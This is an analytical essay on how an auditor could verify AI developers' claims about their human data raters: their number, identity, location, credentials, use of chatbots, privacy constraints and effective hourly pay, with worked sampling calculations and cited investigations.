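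The right to inspect a vendor's records belongs to Google, so a regulator or trade union could not rely on it. It also expires one year after the agreement ends. If a vendor's contract ended in January 2025 and the developer advertised the raters in March 2026, the right would have lapsed.

Subcontracting weakens the audit right further. The template requires Google's written consent before a vendor delegates any work, so Google should have a file of approved subcontractors. But the audit clause mentions only the vendor's own records. The auditor might therefore be unable to get records for the missing 500 raters in the earlier example, unless the vendor's subcontract included the same audit right. The template also requires vendors to use directly paid employees unless a work order expressly permits otherwise. An auditor who finds freelancers among the raters can check whether a work order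 allowed them.

OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* extends to subcontractors and "sub-tier suppliers". The company's *Supplier Security Measures* requires suppliers to verify the identity of their employees and temporary workers. An auditor can reasonably ask an OpenAI vendor for proof of those identity checks, though the rule alone does not show that the vendor carried them out.

Developers have the bargaining power to demand better terms. SOMO found that a single client sometimes accounts for 14% to 48% of a data-work vendor's revenue, while large technology companies keep contracts with several vendors at once. A developer that supplies nearly half of a vendor's income could not very convincingly claim that the vendor refused to share its records. SOMO also found that Amazon checks labelling vendors on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity, technology controls and employee non-disclosure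 agreements, but it found no sign that Amazon checks labour conditions. A client that can require every worker to sign a non-disclosure agreement could also require a verifiable list of workers.

This power also gives vendors a reason to hide problems, because admitting them could mean losing a large client. The power fades once the contract ends. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, and it said the work would go to new suppliers. A claim about Google's raters for all of 2024 could therefore depend on records from a vendor with little reason left to help. The raters may also scatter. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, cites reporting that more than 1,000 Kenyan data workers suddenly faced redundancy after Meta ended its contract with Sama.

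A developer that wants to be able to prove its claims should include a right to audit in the master contract before work starts. The clause should name rater records, bind every subcontractor and last for as long as the developer makes those claims.

### How many raters must an auditor check?

An auditor who has the records still cannot trace every label, but a fairly small random sample can rule out widespread invention. If a share p of the raters are ghosts, the chance that one randomly chosen rater is genuine is 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all genuine is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the auditor wants this chance to be at most 5%, which gives:

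n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 checks. If all 59 raters are genuine, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that under 5% of the list are ghosts, because a list with more would produce such a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The required number rises if the auditor decides in advance to tolerate one ghost in the sample:

| Share of ghosts to rule out | Checks needed if none is a ghost | Checks needed if one is a ghost |
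|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The PCAOB's sampling standard has a similar example, in which 60 items without a failure are enough when the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5%. The auditor must fix the sample size in advance, because an auditor who finds a listed rater who did no work among the first 59 and keeps sampling until the result looks acceptable gives the developer several chances to pass.

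The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the list. To rule out that 1% of the listed raters are ghosts, an auditor needs around 290 checks whether the list has 4,000 raters or 10,000. This makes large projects practical to audit. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites an internal document according to which OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

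Estimating a percentage takes more checking. If an auditor checks 400 randomly chosen raters and half are women, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 55%. That range is too wide for the criterion suggested earlier for "half of them women", which allowed 48% to 52%. A margin of two points would require checking about 1,500 of the 4,000 raters.

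The auditor can check fewer records if the developer has recorded each rater's sex. The auditor counts the women on the list, then checks a random sample of entries. If all 149 entries in a sample are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the entries on the list are wrong, and so that the listed percentage of women is off by less than two percentage points. Establishing that an entry is correct requires checking the rater's identity, which is a separate problem.

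#### Sampling labels, vendors and suspicious accounts

Sampling at random from the list of raters gives each rater the same chance of selection, which suits a claim about headcount. Sampling at random from the labels makes raters who produced more labels more likely to be selected. This suits a claim about whose judgments trained the model, and it is more likely to catch fake raters credited with many labels.

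In the earlier example, 400 of the 4,000 raters gave 80% of the labels. If 20 of those 400 are ghosts with that group's average workload, they make up 0.5% of all raters but account for 4% of all labels. A sample of 59 raters would have about a 26% chance of including at least one ghost, while a sample of 59 labels would have a 91% chance of including at least one label from a ghost.

An auditor may also want a separate answer for each vendor. If one vendor supplied only 100 of the 4,000 raters, a general sample of 59 would include one or two of its people on average, and none about 22% of the time. Finding one or two of them genuine would be weak evidence about the rest. To rule out 5% ghosts at that vendor, the auditor would have to check 45 of the 100.

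Finally, the auditor should look at suspicious accounts, such as those that share a bank account or work implausibly fast. Cox reports that the contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI already look for people who finish very quickly, since they may be using AI to produce their answers. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, auditors cannot extend results from a targeted search to the whole population, so finding 10 ghosts among 20 suspicious accounts does not mean that half the raters are ghosts. A good audit would therefore use a random sample to estimate the share of ghosts and a targeted one to look for fraud.

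### Contacting raters directly

In the last step of the trail, the re-contact check, the auditor contacts a rater listed in the records and asks whether they did the work. Financial auditors do something similar when they write to a company's bank or customers. PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the standard for this practice, requires the auditor to choose whom to ask, send the request and receive the answer directly.

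Contacting raters through the vendor's messaging system would give the vendor control over the evidence, though it is often the easiest way to reach them. The vendor could withhold a message from an unhappy rater or reply on behalf of an invented one. The standard forbids auditors to use an intermediary if the audited company can override the intermediary's safeguards. Getting contact details from the payment company would be safer, where privacy law allows it.

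The question should not give away the answer. An auditor should ask "Which projects did you work on, and when?" rather than "Did you work on Project X from March to June?", because a rater could simply say yes to the second. The PCAOB notes that open questions can give more reliable evidence but may get fewer replies. It also treats a purely oral reply as no reply, so an auditor who telephones raters should also ask for a short written answer.

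Many real raters will be afraid to respond. The agreement that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained from Sama treats employee information as confidential, lasts five years after the job ends and allows the company to seek court orders against the worker. Dias reports that workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when they accept a task, and quotes Appen's terms, which bar workers from discussing confidential information in outside groups or chats. In Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, a former data labeller in Colombia describes people too scared even to say the word "NDA".

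Google's template allows Google to share confidential information with professional advisers who need it and have a duty to keep it secret. That may let an auditor read the contracts, but it does not free a rater from a separate agreement with the vendor. Each vendor and subcontractor should therefore sign a release that names the auditor and lists the permitted topics, and should promise in it not to punish anyone for answering. The auditor should send the release to raters with the first message.

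Unions and online worker groups can help an auditor find raters who are missing from the developer's list. Dias reached data workers in Brazil by contacting them directly and joining the groups where they help each other with tasks. Group members are not a random sample, so an auditor could not use them to estimate what share of raters is missing. But even one confirmed rater who is not on the list shows that it is incomplete.

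### When 160 of 400 raters do not answer

Suppose the auditor draws 400 raters at random, reaches 240 and finds that all of them are genuine. The other 160 could all be invented, so the share of invented raters in the sample could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. A random sample of 240 with no invented raters would support a claim that under 1.3% are invented, but the auditor can't treat the 240 who answered as a random sample, because invented people are much less likely than real ones to answer.

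When auditors test a company's controls and can apply neither the planned check nor an alternative to an item, the PCAOB tells them ordinarily to count it as a failure. The AUASB's Australian sampling standard makes this mandatory and applies the same rule to tests of individual transactions. Under that rule, the auditor would count 40% of the 400 raters as ghosts. This is probably unfair to the developer, since people change their phone numbers, leave the industry or fear their old employer. But it gives the developer a reason to help the auditor find the missing raters.

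If a rater does not answer, the auditor should first try again through other channels, in the rater's own language, and offer to pay for the rater's time. If the rater still does not answer, the auditor may be able to accept other evidence. A payment company might confirm that it checked a person's identity and that this person withdrew the money, or the vendor might have a recorded video interview from when it hired the rater. The auditor should decide which evidence counts before looking at it. A signed agreement from the vendor's files should not be enough, because a vendor that invented a rater could also forge the signature.

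If tracing all 160 is too expensive, the auditor can choose 50 of them at random and spend the remaining budget on finding those. If all 50 are genuine, the auditor can be 95% confident that there are at most seven ghosts among the 160. The upper limit on the share of ghosts in the original sample then falls from 40% to under 2%. For the whole list of 4,000, the limit would be a little over 3%, with at least 90% confidence after accounting for both rounds of sampling. If five of the 50 can't be traced, the auditor should count them as ghosts. The estimate would then be 16 ghosts among the 160, or 4% of the original sample, before allowing for sampling error.

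The auditor can also compare response rates by vendor. If one vendor supplied 100 of the 400 raters and 90 of them did not answer, compared with 70 of the other 300, the problem is probably specific to that vendor. It may have dismissed all its raters after losing its contract, or it may have invented some. The auditor could then investigate that vendor separately and, if its raters still could not be found, exclude them from the conclusion and state how many of the 4,000 they represent.

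## Are the raters who and where the records say they are?

Payment records and re-contact checks can establish that someone exists and received money for labels, but not that the person is a nurse, lives in Spain or did the rating personally. People sometimes claim traits they don't have in order to qualify for work. They also rent out their accounts, disguise their location or let a chatbot do the task. The vendor may not know that any of this is happening.

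### False claims of eligibility

*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on MTurk in which a substantial number of workers misstated their demographics, the products they owned or other traits to get into a study. Some of the studies stated the entry requirement. In others, workers inferred it from being turned away earlier or from seeing similar studies. Hiding the requirement is therefore only a partial defence, because rejected workers can try again with different answers, such as a different gender.

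Chandler and Paolacci also found that impostors can make up a large share of the people admitted when the trait is rare. Suppose a vendor screens 10,000 applicants, everyone who has the trait says so, and 5% of the others lie:

| Applicants who have the trait | Genuine people admitted | Impostors admitted | Impostors, as a share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
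| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

In the last row, 95% of applicants answered honestly, yet five out of six people admitted are impostors. A rate of lying that barely affects a claim about women could invalidate a claim about nurses, who are much rarer. An auditor should therefore spend most of their time checking claims about rare traits, especially those that qualify raters for well-paid work.

The 5% is invented, but it may be too low. Langkammer, writing for the Penn Memory Center, describes an experiment that measured lying without checking any individual. Some participants could take a paid online survey only if they reported a particular flu-vaccine status, while a control group was paid whatever they answered. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so true vaccination rates should have been about equal, and they could attribute any extra reports of the required status to lying. Between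 10.5% and 22.8% of participants lied, depending on the group. At 10.5%, the share of impostors in the last row of the table would rise to 91%.

Asking for proof can greatly reduce the number of people who claim to qualify. In a 2017 paper on misrepresentation on MTurk, Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study that sought people who had written more than 10 Yelp reviews. Almost 900 workers began it, and all but 33 dropped out when the researcher asked for a screenshot as proof. Some who left may have been honest but unwilling to take the trouble, so the number of impostors is unknown. But a developer that relied on the screening question alone would have reported a group more than 25 times as large as the one that remained. According to *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, a later review of such problems, Wessling and colleagues identified between 24% and 83% of respondents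 as probable impostors, depending on the study.

An auditor can easily look for contradictions by comparing what the holder of an account has claimed in different projects. Wessling and colleagues mention a cancer study in which 17% of respondents had the same worker IDs as people in a shoulder study. A person can have both conditions, but it is harder to explain why the same account holder would claim to be a nurse in March and a tax lawyer in May.

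These studies are old, and they recruited survey participants, not raters. Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists but gives no general rate. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, a 2026 study of young adults in Jamaica and the United Kingdom, reports seven suspected impostors in its first two online UK focus groups. These participants gave vague answers, seemed not to know British supermarkets and sent emails with timestamps from other time zones. The researchers could form these suspicions because they had talked with the participants at length, whereas a vendor that only receives clicks from a rater has much less evidence.

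### Rented accounts and disguised locations

Vendors often pay different rates in different countries, so a false location can be worth money. Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, reviewed 38 of their own surveys, with 24,930 respondents over five years. They had asked for US workers with good approval ratings. Using a database of internet addresses, they flagged people who had connected from abroad or through a virtual private server, a rented computer that can make a user appear to be somewhere else. They found a recent spike in such respondents, so a good approval rating evidently did not guarantee a worker's location.

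Location checks can also leave a misleading record. *Upon Repeated Reflection* describes a study from August 2018 that was open only to workers in the United States. The software blocked a relatively high number of attempts from Venezuela, and some of the same worker IDs then reappeared with a false US location. An auditor who saw only the successful log-ins would have placed these workers in the United States. Vendors should therefore keep records of failed log-ins, and auditors should ask for them.

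Those workers disguised their own accounts. Renting someone else's account is harder to detect because the identity papers are real. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, found Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance raters, and on similar platforms such as CrowdGen and Prolific. The account's owner lives in a country with high pay and passes the identity check. A "tasker" in a poorer country then does the work for a share of the earnings. Taskers hide their location with a residential proxy, a service that routes their traffic through an ordinary home connection in the owner's country. Platforms can recognise many commercial VPNs by their well-known IP addresses, but a residential proxy's address looks like that of any other home connection.

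The reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the resident's name. He used a Spanish proxy, and Outlier's confirmation message arrived on the reporters' Spanish phone. They stopped when the system asked for a photo ID, so they didn't establish whether the account would have passed. In a second test, they advertised for taskers and offered 40% of an account's earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One said that a Canadian account owner paid him 50%, and another showed images of his work on an Italian account, including the proxy's address.

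Some of this evidence is weak. The sellers had reason to exaggerate, and one took $100 from the reporters and never delivered an account. Nobody has shown what share of Outlier's accounts are rented. Outlier did not directly say whether it can be certain that the people who sign up are the ones doing the work. It said every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it uses behavioral signals to detect fraud and deactivates accounts as necessary. One Kenyan organizer complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests its controls catch many such accounts.

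Account sharing can distort a headcount in both directions. A developer might have counted those 40 accounts as 40 raters, whether five people or a hundred worked on them. AlgorithmWatch also notes that family members sometimes share an account, with whoever is free doing the tasks. In that case the headcount is too low, and the age and sex on file describe only one of the people whose judgments trained the model.

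### Evidence for location and profession

The criterion suggested earlier for "in 30 countries" was the country where the rater did most of the work. No ordinary record proves this directly. The table ranks three kinds of evidence by how well each can confirm a country on its own, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it shows about an honest rater | What happens if the account is rented |
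|---|---|---|
| Tax and payout records | Country of tax residence, and where the money went | They describe the owner, who forwards a share to the tasker |
| Government identity document | Identity, and citizenship or residence at the date of issue | It is genuine but belongs to the owner |
| Device and network data | Where the device seemed to be in each session | A proxy shows the owner's country |

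Tax and payout records come first because they cover a period of time and outside institutions hold copies. A passport is better evidence of who a rater is, but someone with a Filipino passport could be working in Dubai. Network data is more direct evidence of where a rater works, but a cheap proxy can falsify it.

Network data is the most useful of the three for refuting a claim. A Kenyan IP address on a Spanish account for several weeks is strong evidence against the record, though a Spanish address proves little, because a tasker using a proxy could produce one too. A single log-in from an unexpected country is enough to justify a closer look, so an auditor should examine entire log-in histories, not only the latest session. Clock and keyboard settings may also help refute a claim, though many honest people in Madrid have laptops set to English.

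All three kinds of evidence can be consistent and still identify the wrong person. To catch a rented account, someone has to compare the face of the person at the keyboard with the identity document during paid work, not only at sign-up. An owner who sits next to the tasker can still pass the check. Unannounced checks make this harder to arrange, particularly if the owner and the tasker live on different continents.

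Professional claims are easier to verify when the profession has a licence register. For a doctor, the auditor would look up the licence, compare the name and date of birth with the rater's identity document, and check that the licence was valid when the rater did the work. Many registers are public, so an impostor can copy a real doctor's name and number from one. The auditor should therefore also contact the doctor through the register or the hospital, not through the details in the vendor's file. OpenAI's claim covers 260 physicians, few enough for an auditor to check every one. Dealing with registers in up to 60 countries would be harder, because some registers may not answer an outside auditor.

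The auditor can confirm a rater's degree with the university, usually with the graduate's permission. A scanned certificate from the vendor's file is much weaker evidence. A confirmed degree would support the claim that a rater "has a doctorate in chemistry" but not that the rater "works as a chemist", which an employer would need to confirm.

Many kinds of expertise have no register. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared language models and people at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. Local students were right 80.8% of the time and did better than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English. The researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowdworkers for poor work, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93. When there is no register, a developer would do better to claim that its raters "passed a test of English usage" than that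 they were "English experts", because an auditor can inspect the test, the pass mark and the scores.

### When a chatbot does the rating

A rater with a genuine passport and medical licence can still paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer, which is then recorded as a doctor's judgment.

The best-known measurements are in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid MTurk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They had trained a detector on summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. Of the workers' 46 summaries, the detector classed 15 (33%) as AI-written on a strict setting and 21 (46%) on a looser one. Keystroke records showed that only five summaries involved no pasting, and the detector classed all five as human on the strict setting.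 GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, did less well, recognising only six of 10 summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) is a larger follow-up that used workers from Prolific, a platform for research participants. About a third of 168 workers used AI for the same type of task. The team then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task, some of which asked workers not to use AI or made copying harder. An estimated 27.6% of workers used AI when there were no restrictions. Directly asking them not to use it and showing the text as an image lowered the estimate to 15.9%.

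Three results from the follow-up matter to an auditor:

- **Workers often denied using AI.** The researchers had a separate set of strict signs, such as an impossibly fast finish or leftover text from ChatGPT's website. These signs identified 31 users, of whom only 11 admitted it. A re-contact check that asks "Did you use AI?" would therefore miss many people who did.
- **The AI summaries looked better.** They kept about 40% of the essential keywords, against 31% for human ones. A vendor that checks only quality may end up rewarding the raters who use AI.
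- **Prevention can destroy evidence.** If a platform disables pasting, it can no longer use pasting as a sign of AI use.

These rates come from writing tasks done in 2023, and writing suits a chatbot unusually well. A rater who only chooses between two answers leaves no prose to analyse, so an auditor can't use either experiment to estimate how many preference labels come from AI. The auditor would have to rely on timing, session recordings and patterns in the choices. For example, an auditor could give the same comparisons to several chatbots and look for raters who agree with one of them much more than they agree with other people. Careful people and good models will often agree too, so high agreement would only be a reason to investigate.

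By 2026, contractors on OpenAI projects could be removed for using AI. Cox, reporting for 404 Media in September, spoke to three contractors, two of whom said that colleagues had lost their jobs for it. One described it as the surest way to get removed quickly and said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which supplies expert contractors. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts establish that the practice exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

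Cox also obtained instructions for the people who review other contractors' work. The instructions forbid GPTZero and every other AI detector because "they are not reliable". Reviewers must judge the overall pattern and not reveal what made them suspicious, since contractors could then hide it more easily. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar.

This is sensible for decisions about individuals, but an auditor can still use an imperfect detector to estimate a total. The auditor first has to measure its errors on known human and AI answers to the same task. The estimate is then:

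share of AI answers = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI answers, wrongly flags 10% of human ones and flags 30% of the sample. The estimated share of AI answers is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 25%. A quarter of the flagged answers would be human, so nobody should lose a job because of the flag alone. The follow-up on Prolific used this kind of correction. The correction becomes unreliable when raters switch to a chatbot that the auditor did not test.

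The auditor should also ask what happened to the labels from raters whom vendors removed. If the developer dropped those raters from its headcount but kept their labels, the published number would make the dataset look cleaner than it was.

Checks for AI use and the identity checks in this section won't catch raters who don't try to answer well. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

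### Traits that only the rater can report

Sex, ethnicity and belief are harder to verify than age and profession because outside records for them are incomplete or don't exist. Many passports state a sex, but a survey may ask about gender identity, and the two can differ without anyone lying. Few countries issue an official record of ethnicity, and the categories vary between surveys. If none of them fits, as with South Asians in OpenAI's 2022 table, even an honest answer can be misleading. For religious or political belief, the person's own answer is usually the only evidence.

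An auditor can still confirm that the published totals for such answers match the individual responses. The auditor should read the question and the options as raters saw them, and check whether the developer merged categories or filled in missing answers afterwards. An independent surveyor can then ask a random sample of raters the same question again. If 291 of 300 raters give the same answer as before, the vendor probably recorded the answers faithfully. The other nine answers may differ because of typing errors, false entries or raters who now describe themselves differently.

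Asking the same question in two surveys mainly catches errors and entries that the vendor made up. Matching answers may still be false, because a man who registered as a woman to join a project has good reason to give the same answer again, particularly if he thinks the vendor will see it.

The circumstances in which raters first answered questions about themselves may be more informative. Their answers deserve more trust if the vendor asked after hiring, when no work depended on the answers, and less if the vendor was trying to fill a quota. If a vendor needed 500 more women in March and 300 accounts changed from male to female that month, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the new entries. The auditor can only check this if the vendor keeps dated copies of old profiles instead of overwriting them.

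A developer can also run an experiment like the one on flu vaccines to estimate how many applicants lie to qualify. The developer would tell a random half of new applicants that a project needs people over 50, tell the other half nothing, and compare the ages the two groups report. The difference gives the estimate but doesn't show who lied. The same method works equally well for ethnicity or belief, although advertising for workers by those traits may be illegal.

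### The complaints against Outlier

Stronger identity checks require more surveillance of people who often have little power to refuse. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its treatment of Outlier workers. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the platform has more than 900,000 workers. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each complaint concerns an individual worker.

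Noyb's complaints against Scale AI object to identity checks by a company called Persona, which require workers to submit identity documents and video of their faces. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints describe these checks as invasive and repeated without explanation. The complaints also allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people at work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole session. According to noyb, some of the trackers send data to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The complaints also say that Scale AI did not answer workers who asked for their own data.

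Rijo reports that Scale AI told The Register the complaints are unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises a fuller reply to Reuters, in which Scale AI said that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and ensure accurate pay. Scale AI also said that contributors switch on the screen recording themselves, and that it neither sells their personal data nor uses it to train customers' models. As of early November, no regulator had established any wrongdoing.

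Some of the disputed practices are more useful as evidence than others. Repeated face checks are intrusive, but they are one of the few ways to detect the account rental that AlgorithmWatch described. A session replay could show whether a rater read both answers or pasted them into a chatbot. A vendor could remove trackers that report to advertising networks without losing any evidence about its raters.

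Even useful records may be deleted before an auditor arrives. Popular AI describes an Outlier notice from August 2026 under which monitored projects can capture a worker's screen about once a minute. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it may keep screen video for 90 days. It can keep identity data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. An auditor who came a year after a project ended might find the face checks but almost certainly no ordinary screen images. Storing the images longer would solve this but reduce workers' privacy. It would be better for the auditor to inspect a random sample of sessions while the project is running, record the result of each check and let the images be deleted on schedule.

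### What the GDPR leaves an auditor able to see

The GDPR permits companies to process personal data only on certain legal grounds. Article 9 also bans, with some exceptions, processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious belief, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation. The ban also covers biometric data used to identify someone, such as a face scan matched against a passport photo. Only the ordinary rules apply to sex, age, nationality and profession, so an auditor will usually find it easier to get records for a claim about women or doctors than for one about ethnic minorities.

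Explicit consent is one exception to the ban, but it must be freely given, and a rater may fear losing work by refusing. In the Outlier notice, contributors may refuse screen monitoring, but they then cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. Scale AI's public reply emphasised that workers agree to the monitoring, yet its legal ground is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to weigh its needs against the person's rights, and not GDPR consent. Legitimate interests may be enough for payment records or log-in histories, but an auditor who wants to see sensitive data, such as answers about ethnicity, also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9.

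The law also requires companies to collect no more data than a purpose needs, to keep it no longer than necessary and generally not to reuse it for an incompatible purpose. A vendor that collected passports to prevent fraud can't assume that it may send copies to a developer's auditor. It should tell raters about possible audits when it hires them. The auditor, in turn, should ask for the least revealing record that settles the question:

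| Question | What the auditor probably needs | What can stay with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone check the rater's identity? | Result and date for each rater code, plus a supervised look at a small sample of documents | Copies of passports and face videos |
| Where did the rater work? | Country and date of each session, including failed log-ins | Home address and exact location |
| Is the rater a doctor? | Name and licence number | Health and bank details |
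| What ethnicity did raters report? | Totals, and voluntary answers to an independent survey | Named individual answers |

Replacing names with codes reduces the risk but usually does not make data anonymous, because someone at the vendor can still match each code to a person. Totals can also reveal personal information. If a developer has one rater in Luxembourg and publishes raters' religion by country, it discloses that rater's religion. The auditor may have to combine countries with few raters, which makes the published claim less precise. Credentials that confirm a fact without revealing the person's identity could reduce this problem for some traits.

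Fully anonymous surveys, like those OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2022, avoid most of these duties but prevent anyone from linking an answer to a rater's labels. As a compromise, an independent survey firm could hold the key that links answers to rater codes. The firm could calculate what share of labels came from each group, give the auditor only the totals, and destroy the key after the audit. The developer and vendor would never see who gave which answer.

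Raters can also help an auditor by requesting their own data and passing it on, as the African content moderators mentioned earlier did. But noyb says four Outlier contributors asked for theirs and received no reply. An auditor could use volunteers' files to find false records, but not to estimate how common they are.

Raters must also be free not to answer questions about ethnicity or belief. An auditor may count a listed rater who can't be found as a ghost, but shouldn't treat a refusal to state one's religion as a false record, because that would punish people for using a legal right. The conclusion should cover only the raters who answered. If 2,900 of 4,000 raters reported their ethnicity, the auditor could confirm that the developer had added up those answers correctly, and should state that the ethnicity of the other 1,100 is unknown.

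## Were the raters paid what the developer says?

Pay is easier to check than ethnicity or belief, because a payment leaves records with both the sender and the recipient. The harder part is settling what the claim means. A developer that advertises an hourly figure for its raters could have any of four in mind, shown here for an invented project:

| Figure | Amount | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
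| What the developer pays the vendor per hour of work | $30 | Work orders and invoices |
| Advertised rate | "Up to $20" | Saved copies of job adverts |
| Rate per paid hour | $15 | Payout file, and the hours the vendor agreed to pay for |
| Effective hourly pay | $10.18 | Bank records, task logs and raters' accounts of their time |

All four can be accurate at once. Only effective hourly pay describes what raters earn for their time, and it is the hardest to establish because no single record covers all the hours.

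### OpenAI, Sama and the $12.50 hour

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, found a large gap between what OpenAI paid for data labeling and what the workers received. From November 2021, about three dozen employees of the vendor Sama in Kenya labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. The labels were for a tool that detects toxic text, not for RLHF, but OpenAI bought the work through a vendor in the same way. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, according to payslips, other internal documents and interviews with four employees.

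Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. It also said the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for managing pay.

Sama's point about costs is reasonable, and the gap doesn't show how much of the $12.50 it kept as profit. But a developer that quoted such a rate as its raters' pay would badly mislead readers. An auditor with the payroll and attendance records of three dozen people could quickly settle the dispute over whether the lowest wage was $1.32 or $1.46.

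The auditor would also have to decide what counts as pay. The most junior workers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was so explicit. Perrigo compares their hourly pay of $1.32 after tax with the $1.52 minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. Minimum wages usually apply before tax, so a fair comparison needs both figures on the same basis.

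### What an advert proves

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising that rate for attorneys. An advert is evidence of an offer, but it doesn't show how many lawyers got the work or for how many hours.

Pay per task is hard to compare with an hourly claim. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (Dawn, 2025), an AFP story, reports that Outlier lists expert work at $30 to $50 an hour, while a Venezuelan woman who works for five labeling platforms earns between 5 and 25 cents a task. At 25 cents, a two-minute task pays $7.50 an hour and a ten-minute task pays $1.50. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. An auditor would have to ask which hours the company counts when it calculates those rates.

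### Counting all the hours

The calculation itself is simple:

effective hourly pay = (pay − fees − costs) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose a rater works 30 paid hours in a week at $15 an hour and spends another 12 unpaid hours on training, tests and waiting for tasks. The payment company takes a 5% fee, so the rater keeps $427.50 of the $450 earned. Over 42 hours, that is about $10.18 an hour. Most of the drop comes from the unpaid time, which alone would have lowered the rate to $10.71. The fee alone would have lowered it to $14.25.

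The criteria should list the costs that count, such as equipment or internet access, and specify how to treat income tax. They should also distinguish a rater who has to stay at the computer in case a task appears, and is therefore working, from one who glances at a phone twice in an evening. Many raters use several platforms and may wait on one while earning on another, so the auditor should not count such an hour as unpaid.

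### How much time goes unpaid?

The best measurements of pay come from MTurk. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used data from 2,676 workers who chose to install a browser extension. The extension recorded when they accepted, submitted or gave up each of 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and about 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

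Yet the people and companies who posted the tasks paid $11.58 an hour on average. That average gives someone who posted a single task as much weight as one who posted more than 400,000, and it leaves out tasks that workers abandoned. A developer could honestly report this average even if most workers earned far less.

Workers spent 32% of the recorded hours on tasks that they started and then returned without pay. This figure may be somewhat too high. Half of the returned tasks took under 30 seconds but the average was over six minutes, so some workers probably left tasks open while they were away. Rejected work accounted for under 1% of the hours, but the researchers knew the outcome of only about 30% of the tasks.

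The hourly rate also depends on how working time is counted. Workers often accept several tasks at once to reserve them, so adding up the time from acceptance to submission counts some minutes twice. When Hara and colleagues merged the overlapping tasks, the median stretch of work paid $3.18 an hour. When they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks, it paid $1.77. The median worker's hourly pay differed less between the two methods, at $2.11 and $1.99. An auditor should choose the method before seeing the results.

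In *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) recorded more kinds of unpaid work, including searching for tasks, messaging the people who posted them and checking whether payment had arrived. They followed 100 MTurk workers for a week, recruiting them through a paid task on the platform and mailing lists from earlier studies. The workers spent a median of 33% of their time on unpaid work. Counting that time lowered the median wage from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. The workers' unpaid time was probably higher than this, because the researchers didn't count breaks or time spent reading instructions.

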